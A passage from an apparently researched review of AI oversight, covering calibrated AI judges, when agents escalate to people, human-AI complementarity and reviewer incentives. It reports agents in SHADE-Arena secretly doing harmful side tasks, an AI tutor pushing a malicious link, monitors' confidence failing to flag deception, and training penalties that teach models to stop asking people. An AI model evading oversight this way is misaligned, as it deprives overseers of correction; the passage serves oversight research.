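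The confidence comes from a technique called Simulated Annotators. The researchers show the judge five labelled comparisons as examples of one annotator's preferences and ask it to predict that annotator's verdict on a new pair. They do this for five simulated annotators and average the probabilities the judge gives each answer. If the five probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.68.

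On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. When the researchers replaced the annotators' labels with coin flips, the calibration error was still only 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the prompt, and the annotators' actual preferences added a little more, so the method's name may overstate their role.

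The procedure then chooses the threshold using 500 comparisons with human labels. It starts with a very high threshold, which accepts few verdicts, and lowers it gradually. At each level it counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The bound is the highest rate that would still have at least a 10% chance of producing so few disagreements. The procedure stops when the bound exceeds the limit and keeps the last threshold that passed.

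Suppose the limit is 15% and a threshold accepts 200 verdicts, of which 20 disagree with people. The observed disagreement rate is 10% and the bound is about 13%, so the threshold passes. A lower threshold accepts 260 verdicts with 34 disagreements. The observed rate of 13% is still under the limit, but the bound is about 16%, so the procedure goes back to the previous threshold.

In symbols, with $\alpha$ as the permitted disagreement rate and $\lambda$ as the chosen threshold, the guarantee is

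$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

and it holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random choice of calibration cases. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.1$, at least nine out of ten calibration sets should produce a threshold whose accepted verdicts agree with people at least 85% of the time. This is an average over all accepted cases, so agreement on one kind of question can be far lower. It is also agreement with people, which is only as good as accuracy if the people are right.

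To save money, the researchers arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged every case first and sent those below its confidence threshold to GPT-3.5-turbo, which sent those below its own threshold to GPT-4-turbo. The researchers calibrated each judge only on the cases that reached it, and divided $\delta$ by three so that the guarantee covered the whole cascade.

They tested it on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on two chatbots' answers. The table shows the results for a target of 85% agreement, across 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases.

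| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold of 0.85 taken at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold with observed agreement above 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold with the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows the result when a developer trusts an overconfident judge's numbers. The third row shows why the procedure needs the bound, since a threshold that barely passes on the calibration cases will fail on new ones about half the time.

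Although GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's decisions, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one annotator, it cost about two thirds as much as asking GPT-4 and covered 60.9% of cases. All three judges are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure works with any judge.

The cascade left 37% of comparisons undecided, and no person reviewed them. If a developer sent them to people, many of the resulting labels would be contestable. In a separate check with a 90% target, an average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on undecided cases, compared with 90% on decided ones.

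Later tests with newer judges were less favourable. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran the same method with a cascade ending in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It met the 85% target in about 90% of runs on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, but in only 74% on a set of summaries and 47% on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Trust or Escalate* assumes that confidence scores roughly rise with human agreement, and Jin, Tao and colleagues blame the failures on scores that didn't always do so. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own trained confidence score ranked cases better and still met the target in only 52% of runs on the Anthropic data.

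The method also has a narrow scope. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), existing guarantees for AI judges cover only choices between two answers. A judge that searches a long proof for its first mistake has many more possible verdicts.

### Policy updates and old calibration data

The upper bound is valid only if the 500 calibration cases are random draws from the same population as the cases the judge will see later. *Trust or Escalate* reports a test of a change in population, in which no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and the test cases. The method still met the 85% target in 91% of runs, though coverage fell to 55%. That is encouraging for judging a new chatbot, but none of the chatbots in the test had been trained against the judge.

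During training, the policy changes after every update, so the error rate among accepted verdicts can change even if the judge behaves exactly as before. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 80% of the policy's answers are correct, about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If training moves on to harder problems and only half of the answers are correct, that share roughly triples to 25%, even with the same threshold. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how easily a calibration set can stop matching the answers being judged, since developers collect it once and keep it.

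The judge's behaviour may also change with the model it judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured judges with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers a judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A score of 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3.

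Applying one calibration to both models made the comparison between them less accurate. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind, and adjusting them with the shared calibration put it 33 points behind.

Two versions of one policy usually differ less than two companies' models do. But training rewards answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and an old calibration set may contain few such answers, which would make the threshold look safer than it is.

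One remedy is to recalibrate on the current policy's answers, but ten recalibrations with 500 labels each take 5,000 labels. If each recalibration's guarantee holds with a probability of exactly 90%, independently of the others, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. A developer who wants 90% confidence in the whole run needs a smaller $\delta$ at each step, which lowers coverage and sends more cases to people.

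### When the model decides whether to ask

So far a developer has set the threshold, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, often decides for itself whether to go ahead or check with someone. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied how eight language models make this choice. They used records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings, with moral dilemmas about self-driving cars as a side test. A model first predicted the outcome, such as whether a guest would cancel, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

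Their ideal threshold, $1 - c/L$, is the cost rule with a reviewer who is always right. If an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. With a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the threshold would be 55%. It is reasonable to assume perfect accuracy when the reviewer is the person whose film ratings the model has to predict, but not when the reviewer is a hotel clerk who has to predict which guests will cancel.

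To separate the models' caution from their beliefs about their own accuracy, the researchers usually told them how reliable a simple statistical prediction was in each situation. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, so both tended to act even when the prediction was only slightly better than a coin flip. It was 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, which means that, according to the fitted line, they would escalate more than half the time even if the prediction were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Each estimate comes from a straight line fitted to noisy data, so small differences mean little, but the 38-point gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano is hard to attribute to noise.

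The researchers next withheld the reliability figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rates. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. If a model overestimates its accuracy by a fixed amount, its effective escalation threshold falls by the same amount. For example, a model with a 75% threshold that overestimates its accuracy by 15 points will escalate only when its actual accuracy is below 60%.

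On the moral dilemmas, the models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, almost regardless of the reliability figure.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to correct the behaviour by telling the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, by letting them reason for longer, or by doing both. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the ideal threshold of 75%.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
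|---|---|---|
| Reliability figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen, because it improved the model's predictions but also made it escalate less. More reasoning helped once the model was also given the costs to reason about.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that read the reliability figure, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of a review. Its decisions were then almost always right, even on the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training. But without the reliability figure in the prompt, accuracy fell to about 84%, because the model had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own $p$. It made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%,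 and calculated correctly from there. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact number matters most, it was right only 48–68% of the time.

### How a penalty on interruptions teaches silence

Developers have good reason to discourage questions, since an agent that asks about everything saves no work. A simple way to do this is to subtract a penalty $k$ from the reward each time the model asks. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards asking only when $q - p > k/L$, where $L$ is now the penalty for a wrong answer. This is the cost rule if $k$ equals the real cost of a review. With $L = 40$ and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, a penalty of 4 gives the correct threshold of 0.70. A penalty of 12 lowers the threshold to 0.50, at which a calibrated model never asks about two-way choices.

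The penalty can be too high even when it matches the reviewer's wage. The model pays it for every question, but it pays for a wrong answer only if the evaluator notices. If the evaluator catches a share $h$ of wrong answers, whether the model or the reviewer gave them, the condition becomes

$$q - p > \frac{k}{hL}$$

With $k = 4$ and one wrong answer in three caught, the threshold is again 0.50. Missing two in three errors has the same effect as tripling the penalty for asking a question. The effect is worst where the automated evaluator makes the same mistake as the policy, because $h$ is then close to zero. The model then gets a higher reward for not asking, even though these are the cases where a person's answer would be most valuable.

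Once the model hardly ever asks a person, training contains few examples in which asking helped, so later lowering the penalty for asking may not make it ask much more often.

*Act or Escalate?* didn't test this, since its fine-tuning used worked examples without a reward. The closest parallel is the weight that Mozannar and Sontag's method puts on training cases the expert gets right. Lowering it encourages the system to hand over more cases. They suggest tuning the weight like any other technical setting, so how often the system asks may not reflect what a reviewer's time is worth.

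A developer can weaken the incentive by training on some problems with known answers, where $h$ is 1 and wrong guesses reliably lower the model's reward. Alternatively, the developer can drop the penalty, cap the number of reviews, and assign them to the cases where a separate estimate of $q - p$ is largest. The model then gains nothing by not asking, but the developer has to estimate $p$ without relying on the model's stated confidence.

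## How much accuracy people add on escalated cases

The cost rule only favours asking a person who is more likely than the AI judge to be right about the case. Whether such people are available has to be measured for each task. Human and AI verdicts show complementarity when combining them is more accurate than using either alone. Two studies tested for this by pairing live crowdworkers with strong AI raters. The combination gained 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone in the study on fact-checking, and 0.4 in the study on a wide mix of tasks. Both teams collected the human verdicts separately, then calculated how accurate each escalation rule would have been. Neither trained a model on the results.

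### Fact-checking AI-written sentences

Jain and colleagues took their 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The AI rater, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each claim, selected quotations, reasoned about every claim and gave a verdict. It matched the majority label 87.7% of the time.

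The crowdworkers were less accurate. The researchers had selected them for general competence, with no test of fact-checking skill, and let them search the web. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 usable ratings on average, and taking the majority raised accuracy to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which would still leave people behind the AI.)

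The AI's lead came entirely from sentences it was fairly sure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. The overall gain from using the human verdict on those sentences is the share of cases escalated times the difference in accuracy:

$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(0.713-0.605) = 0.146\times 0.108 \approx 0.016$$

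That is about 30 more correct verdicts, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Escalating a larger share of cases usually shrinks the difference between people's accuracy and the AI's on those cases, because the AI is more accurate on the added cases than on those already escalated. Other cut-offs below 0.74 also give higher accuracy than the AI alone.

The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, since Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off because accuracy peaked around there on the same 1,918 sentences. The same cut-off gave 90.3% in a later round of ratings, which is somewhat reassuring. But that round collected new human verdicts on the same sentences and AI verdicts, so nobody has checked whether 0.62 would work on other sentences.

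### Errors that no person saw

An accuracy of 87.7% means that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 escalated sentences. The other 125, or 53%, were among the 1,638 sentences that the AI decided by itself, so even reviewers who never made a mistake would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

Lowering the threshold for escalation wouldn't have solved this. The AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences, while the crowdworkers' majority, judging by the overall figures, was right on about 82%. Sending all of these sentences to the same people would have corrected some errors but introduced many more. To improve accuracy by escalating these sentences, a developer would need either better reviewers or a signal that separates the AI's 125 errors from its roughly 1,500 correct verdicts.

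About 205 errors remained after the human verdicts, and three in five of them were in cases no person had reviewed. If the resulting verdicts became training labels, most of the remaining errors would be in cases where the AI had been fairly confident.

### The price of a corrected error

People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the escalated sentences. By the cost rule, asking them is therefore worthwhile on average if an error costs more than about nine times as much as a review (1/0.108). Each review combined several people's ratings, and at 5.5 ratings a case, it took about 51 ratings to remove one error. The crowdworkers did 25 ratings an hour across the whole set, so each corrected sentence took about two hours of work, and probably more because the escalated sentences were harder.

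Most of that labour went into pooling ratings. In a later round, single unaided ratings were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, 6.8 points better than the AI. One rating per sentence would therefore remove about 19 errors, or one for about every 15 ratings. The other 4.5 ratings per sentence remove only about 11 more, at over 100 ratings per error. These ratios are rough because the two figures come from different groups of raters, but someone on a tight budget should consider carefully whether to ask five people or one.

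The choice of cut-off also made the corrections expensive. Jain and colleagues chose it to maximise accuracy, which treats human labour as free. The last cases added before accuracy stops rising bring almost no benefit, so a developer who has to pay for reviews should escalate fewer than 280 sentences.

### Showing reviewers the AI's work

The AI rater had already searched the web for every sentence, and its findings might help a human rater. They might also mislead the human, since the AI was wrong on 40% of the escalated sentences. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 70 human raters. One group worked unaided, eight saw different selections from the AI's output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

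The only display that improved accuracy significantly showed the AI's search results and selected quotations but left out its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The table gives the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What the rater saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
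| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were very accurate when the AI was right, but far less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered accuracy on the AI's errors. Showing the verdict alone had no clear effect either way.

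Quotations can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A program checked that each one appeared word for word in the search results, so a rater could read the evidence and reach a different verdict. The opposing arguments neither helped nor misled people. Raters may have skipped these arguments, which were twice as long as any other display.

Neither warnings nor bonuses prevented over-reliance on the AI. The raters had read several times that the AI's output could be misleading, and the interface labelled its verdicts as predictions that could be incorrect. The researchers also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on cases the AI got wrong than those who worked unaided.

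The figures in the table also suggest when showing the verdict would help. Compared with evidence alone, the fuller display raised accuracy by about 7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 where the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the fuller display would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right on more than about 74% of the cases shown. Escalation selects cases where the AI is right less often than that. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than people assisted by it.

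### Practice made the assistance unnecessary

The comparison between displays used single ratings, so Jain and colleagues ran another round with the search results and quotations to get pooled verdicts. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using these verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the study. People removed about 67 of the AI's errors, and correcting one error took about four pooled verdicts instead of nine.

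But the evidence may not explain all of the improvement. This round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had practised, while the 89.3% baseline came from the first round. With practice, the accuracy of single unaided ratings on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7% by the final round.

In that final round, everyone had access to the same pool of tasks, and the evidence no longer helped. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when cases were escalated to unaided raters and 90.5% when the raters had evidence. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity changes, and that assistance tested on one group of raters may not suit another, or even the same people a few months later. Every form of assistance also made raters slower,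 so practised raters took longer with the evidence for very little gain in accuracy.

The kind of assistance also matters in other studies, but the best kind differs between them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers with a PDF available. Retrieved passages made them rely on the AI less, while an explanation written by a language model made them rely on the AI more and miss more of its errors. This fits the fact-checking result.

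*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the opposite for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an AI's answer with its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They also corrected more of the AI's wrong answers (47.5% compared with 27.5%), but still failed to correct more than half. The findings may differ because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an explanation, while people have to look up a claim about the outside world and may accept a fluent explanation instead.

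In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), AI recommendations also helped people review court rulings against a party who never responded to the claim. Reviewers caught most of the AI assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. The assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement they checked, which is roughly the situation where the 74% estimate would favour showing a verdict. Reviewers who get only the cases an AI was unsure about are in a different situation.

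### A wider range of tasks, and four more correct answers

Fact-checking suits people with a search engine. To test whether the result carries over to other work, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. (This is a different team from the one that referred uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1.) The questions covered long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and hard-to-find facts. Three of the sources contained conversations or work logs of AI assistants, and the task was to say whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

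GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. At least three of 420 crowdworkers also answered each question. The researchers dropped one source because the AI answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to recalibrate confidence and choose the cut-offs, and tested on the other 952. Testing on separate questions avoids the weakness in the fact-checking study, where researchers chose and tested the cut-off on the same cases.

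The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the crowdworkers' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best escalation rules reached 69.3%, or 660 correct answers compared with the AI's 656. The table shows how much better the rules could have done.

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 390 | 266 |
| AI wrong | 85 | 211 |

Always choosing correctly between the AI's answer and the human answer would have raised accuracy to 77.8%, because there were 85 questions (8.9%) that only people got right. The actual rule sent only nine of those 85 to people. The net gain was four correct answers, so people must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong ones.

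So few of the 85 were escalated because the AI's least confident answers were concentrated on questions that crowdworkers also got wrong. After recalibration, its average confidence was 0.52 on the questions that nobody got right and 0.65 on those that only people got right. A different cut-off would barely have helped. Even the best one, chosen using the test answers, gave 69.5% accuracy.

### No warning on deception

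The three sources on suspicious behaviour made up 19% of the test questions but supplied 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right. Xu and colleagues tried 39 versions of the confidence score, some raw and some recalibrated, and all of them had an AUROC of about 0.50 on these questions, no better than chance.

The worst case was SHADE-Arena, a set of records of AI agents that carry out an ordinary job, such as booking travel, and in some cases also secretly complete a harmful side task. The AI judged 57.8% of the records correctly, and people judged 42.2% correctly, which is worse than a coin flip. At least one of the two was right on 79.7%, so always choosing the correct judgment would have added 22 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, but the escalation rules added none.

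The test set has only 64 SHADE-Arena records. With just two possible answers, it is also easier to be the only one who is right by chance. If two people guessed yes or no at random, each would be the only one right a quarter of the time. So part of the 22 points may have been luck that no escalation rule could have captured. I would not read too much into the size of the opportunity, but the confidence signal clearly failed across all three sources.

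### Assistance on the hardest questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways to help people answer the 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, 122 of which were test questions. Single answers people gave to these questions without help were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI.

In top-2 assistance, crowdworkers saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own. On the 46 questions the AI got right, their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, crowdworkers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

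Most of the improvement therefore came from people accepting correct answers that the AI had already given. This made the human verdicts more accurate but added little when they were combined with the AI's. The best overall accuracy was 69.3% with or without top-2 assistance.

In subtask delegation, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, nine on average, and gave each smaller question an answer and a confidence score. People answered the smaller questions with confidence below 0.8, about one in five, and the AI combined all the answers into a final one. The final answers were right on 29.5% of the questions, compared with 35.2% for the majority answer of unaided people.

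The results varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show, although each task had only a handful of questions. Delegation raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on 20 questions that chain several facts together, such as finding the year of one event and then who took office that year. Each step in these questions is a separate search. Delegation also raised accuracy on the long stories from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people received almost none of the subtasks there, and the AI alone also scored 62.5%. On 12 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Those questions required considering several constraints together, and the AI sometimes answered every part confidently and wrongly.

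Delegation got none of the 17 deception questions right. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI delegating the work divided this case into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people answering them had no chance to report it. The same happened with an agent that moved money to an unauthorised account, where the subtasks dealt with spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI what the evaluation is for before it divides the work. This would be easy to try, but they haven't tested it.

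### How far to trust the 0.4 points

The study was too small to show whether the 0.4-point gain is real. Xu and colleagues estimate its statistical power at 5.4%, so if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study of this size would detect it about once in 19 attempts. A test at the usual 5% significance level gives a false positive almost as often when there is no gain. Xu and colleagues had planned for at least 1,500 questions, based on the larger effect that Jain and colleagues found, but tested on 952 after setting some aside for calibration.

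All the participants were lay raters. On graduate-level science, a specialist might be right where both the AI and a crowdworker are wrong, which would make some of the 211 questions that nobody got right worth escalating. The study also used only one AI model, whose training data may have included some of the public test questions. The participants could use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made their mistakes more like the AI's.

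So the study is weak evidence about the exact size of the gain, but much stronger evidence that it was far below the 8.9 points available. On the fact-checking source in the mix, escalation raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost exactly the gain that Jain and colleagues reported from a similar starting point. This gain was three questions out of 180, so the close match is partly luck.

### Why the gains differ

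An obvious explanation is the gap in accuracy between people and the AI. The AI was 7 points ahead of the pooled crowdworkers in the fact-checking study and 19 points ahead across the nine sources. The further ahead the AI is, the fewer cases where a person is the better choice, and the more accuracy drops when the wrong cases are escalated.

A follow-up from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, shows that a small gap in accuracy between people and the AI is not enough. Its 416 crowdworkers and a Claude Sonnet model were almost equally accurate on 3,957 questions from tasks related to AI oversight. The table compares the three studies. Rishub Jain led or co-led all of them, so they are not independent checks on each other.

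| | Fact-checking | Nine sources | Oversight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People alone, pooled | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| At least one of them right | not reported | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Change from combining them, in points | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 on average |

The last figure is the average over 260 combinations of task, confidence score and type of human help, compared with people or AI, whichever was better. For each combination, the researchers used the routing rule that did best on the test questions. This should have inflated the result, but it was still slightly negative. Some combinations gained accuracy and others lost it, but people and AI being equally accurate on average didn't help the rules choose between them on a given question.

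The accuracy people add also depends on how often they are right when the AI is wrong. On the oversight tasks, people were right on 36.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong. Across the nine sources, the figure was 29%. In fact-checking, single unaided ratings were right on 61.5% of the AI's errors among the 280 escalated sentences. But the raters only had to choose between accurate and inaccurate, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong verdict was right, and guessing would score 50%. On an open question, a person can disagree with the AI and still give a wrong answer. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much more the fact-checkers knew. It does suggest that people are relatively good at correcting an AI on two-way choices, which include the preference comparisons used in RLHF.

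Assistance can make people more likely to be wrong where the AI is wrong. In the October 2026 study, showing people three candidate answers from the AI hardly changed their overall accuracy (62.5% to 61.7%), but their accuracy on the AI's errors dropped from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a newer version of subtask delegation, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the AI's errors dropped by a similar amount. The researchers didn't assign people to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the delegation was helping and missed that people were correcting fewer of the AI's errors.

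I think the remaining factor, the confidence signal, explains most of the difference. In the fact-checking study, the AI's accuracy fell from about 92% above the confidence cut-off to 60.5% below it, while people's fell only from about 82% to 71.3%, so people were more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence cases. Across the nine sources, however, low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for everyone. On the oversight tasks, the AUROC of the AI's stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Both are well above chance, but there was still no reliable gain.

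The AI's confidence estimates only $p$, its own chance of being right, but the cost rule depends on the person's advantage, $q - p$. The October 2026 study therefore also tested routing rules trained to predict that advantage directly, using records of when people and the AI had each been right. These rules also failed to consistently beat whichever of the two, person or AI, was more accurate alone.

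Another idea is to route questions by their content. In one of the deception sources, Xu and colleagues noticed that people caught social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as disguised links. Their errors hardly overlapped, so sending each kind of case to the better judge seemed likely to help. The October 2026 study tested a language model that routed questions this way. The model found more of the cases where people could correct the AI than a rule based on repeated sampling did, but it also overruled more of the AI's correct answers. On the deception tasks, both methods missed many of the same corrections.

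## Keeping reviewers attentive and independent

A reviewer's accuracy depends on how carefully they choose to check each case and whether they see the AI's answer first, but the cost rule treats it as something a developer can measure once and rely on. A reviewer adds nothing by accepting answers without reading them, or by reading carefully but only looking for reasons to agree. Developers can pay reviewers to put in more effort, although this gets expensive as the AI improves. There is less evidence that paying reviewers makes them more independent.

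### Why agreeing pays better than checking

Suppose a reviewer can accept or change the AI's label and earns $1 if the final label is correct. Checking reveals every error but takes a minute, which the reviewer values at 20 cents. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking raises the expected payment from 80 cents to $1, just enough to cover the effort. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer can earn an average of 99 cents per label by accepting everything, and checking adds only 1 cent. To make checking worthwhile, the developer would then have to pay $20 per correct label, or $40 if checking revealed only half of the errors.

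The problem is much smaller when escalation selects cases well. The AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences that Jain and colleagues escalated, so in this example about 50 cents per correct label would be enough. The problem is worst when people check confident verdicts or approve a long series of routine requests, because errors there are rare.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, turned this reasoning into a general model. A reviewer chooses an effort level $a$ between 0 (submitting the AI's answer unread) and 1, and nobody else can observe the choice. Effort has a cost $C(a)$, which rises faster the harder the reviewer works. The AI is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. When it is, the reviewer notices and corrects the error with probability $d(a)$, which rises with effort and reaches 1 at full effort. The submitted answer is therefore right with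 probability

$$1-\varepsilon\,(1-d(a))$$

and the reviewer picks the effort that maximises the expected value of the payment minus $C(a)$.

If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. Yin and colleagues prove this for reviewers who care only about their average pay. Bastani and Cachon (2025) had already described the problem for simpler contracts. Yin and colleagues extend the analysis to any scheme based only on correctness, including random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. Under these schemes, the minimum payment grows at least as fast as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, a lower bound that rises by the same amount with each tenfold drop in the error rate.

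The running example sets $d(a)=a$ and $C(a)=a^2/2$. If costs are measured in dollars, full effort costs the reviewer 50 cents per task and an effort of 0.8 costs 32 cents. With a payment $R$ per correct answer, the reviewer's best effort is $\varepsilon R$, where $\varepsilon$ is the AI's error rate. An effort of 0.8 therefore requires a payment of 4 dollars per correct answer when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 80 dollars when it is wrong 1% of the time.

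Both results assume that payments are never negative. A flat wage with an 80-dollar fine for each wrong answer would create the same incentive at little cost to the developer, but few crowdworkers would accept it. The proof of the general result also requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, so a developer might be able to do better by redesigning the rule as the AI improves.

### Paying people to find planted errors

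Yin and colleagues propose to pay for errors that the developer has planted. A random share $s$ of the tasks are "sentinels", on which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and the developer already knows the right one. Reviewers get a flat wage for every task and a bonus $b$ for each sentinel they answer correctly. They can't tell which tasks are sentinels, so they choose one level of effort for all of them, at the point where

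$$s\,u(b)\,d'(a) = C'(a)$$

Here $u(b)$ is the value of the bonus to the reviewer, and $d'$ and $C'$ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. The AI's error rate no longer appears. In the running example, effort is $s \times b$. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 16 dollars, effort is 0.8 and the bonuses average 64 cents per task, however accurate the AI is.

The researchers tested the method on survey answers, protein measurements and income records, using simulated reviewers whose behavior followed the model. The goal was to estimate, as precisely as a budget allowed, a quantity such as the share of Americans who approved of a candidate's messages after the 2020 election. Combining sentinels with a rule for choosing which cases to label reduced the budget needed by about 80% on the survey and 70% on the protein data. The method also did better than the alternatives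 when the simulated reviewers responded only 25–75% as strongly to the bonus as the developer had assumed.

These simulations show that the statistical method works if people respond to bonuses as modelled, but they don't test whether people respond that way. The model also assumes that checking never makes an answer worse, but real reviewers sometimes replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one, as the crowdworkers did in the study of nine question sources.

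### What sentinels cost, and whether reviewers recognise them

A sentinel takes up a reviewer's time on a case whose answer the developer already has. For a fixed bonus, Yin and colleagues derive the share of sentinels that gives the most precise estimate. With a flat wage $w$, reviewers who value the bonus at its face amount, and sentinels that cost nothing to make, it is

$$s = \frac{-w+\sqrt{w\,(w+b^2)}}{b^2}$$

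With a wage of 1 dollar and a bonus of 4 dollars, about 20% of tasks should be sentinels. With a bonus of 16 dollars, the share drops to 6%. Wages and bonuses together come to about 2 dollars per new label in both cases. If each sentinel costs 10 dollars to make, sentinels add about 2.40 dollars per new label in the first case and 60 cents in the second. A high cost per sentinel is therefore a reason to use few of them and pay a large bonus for each.

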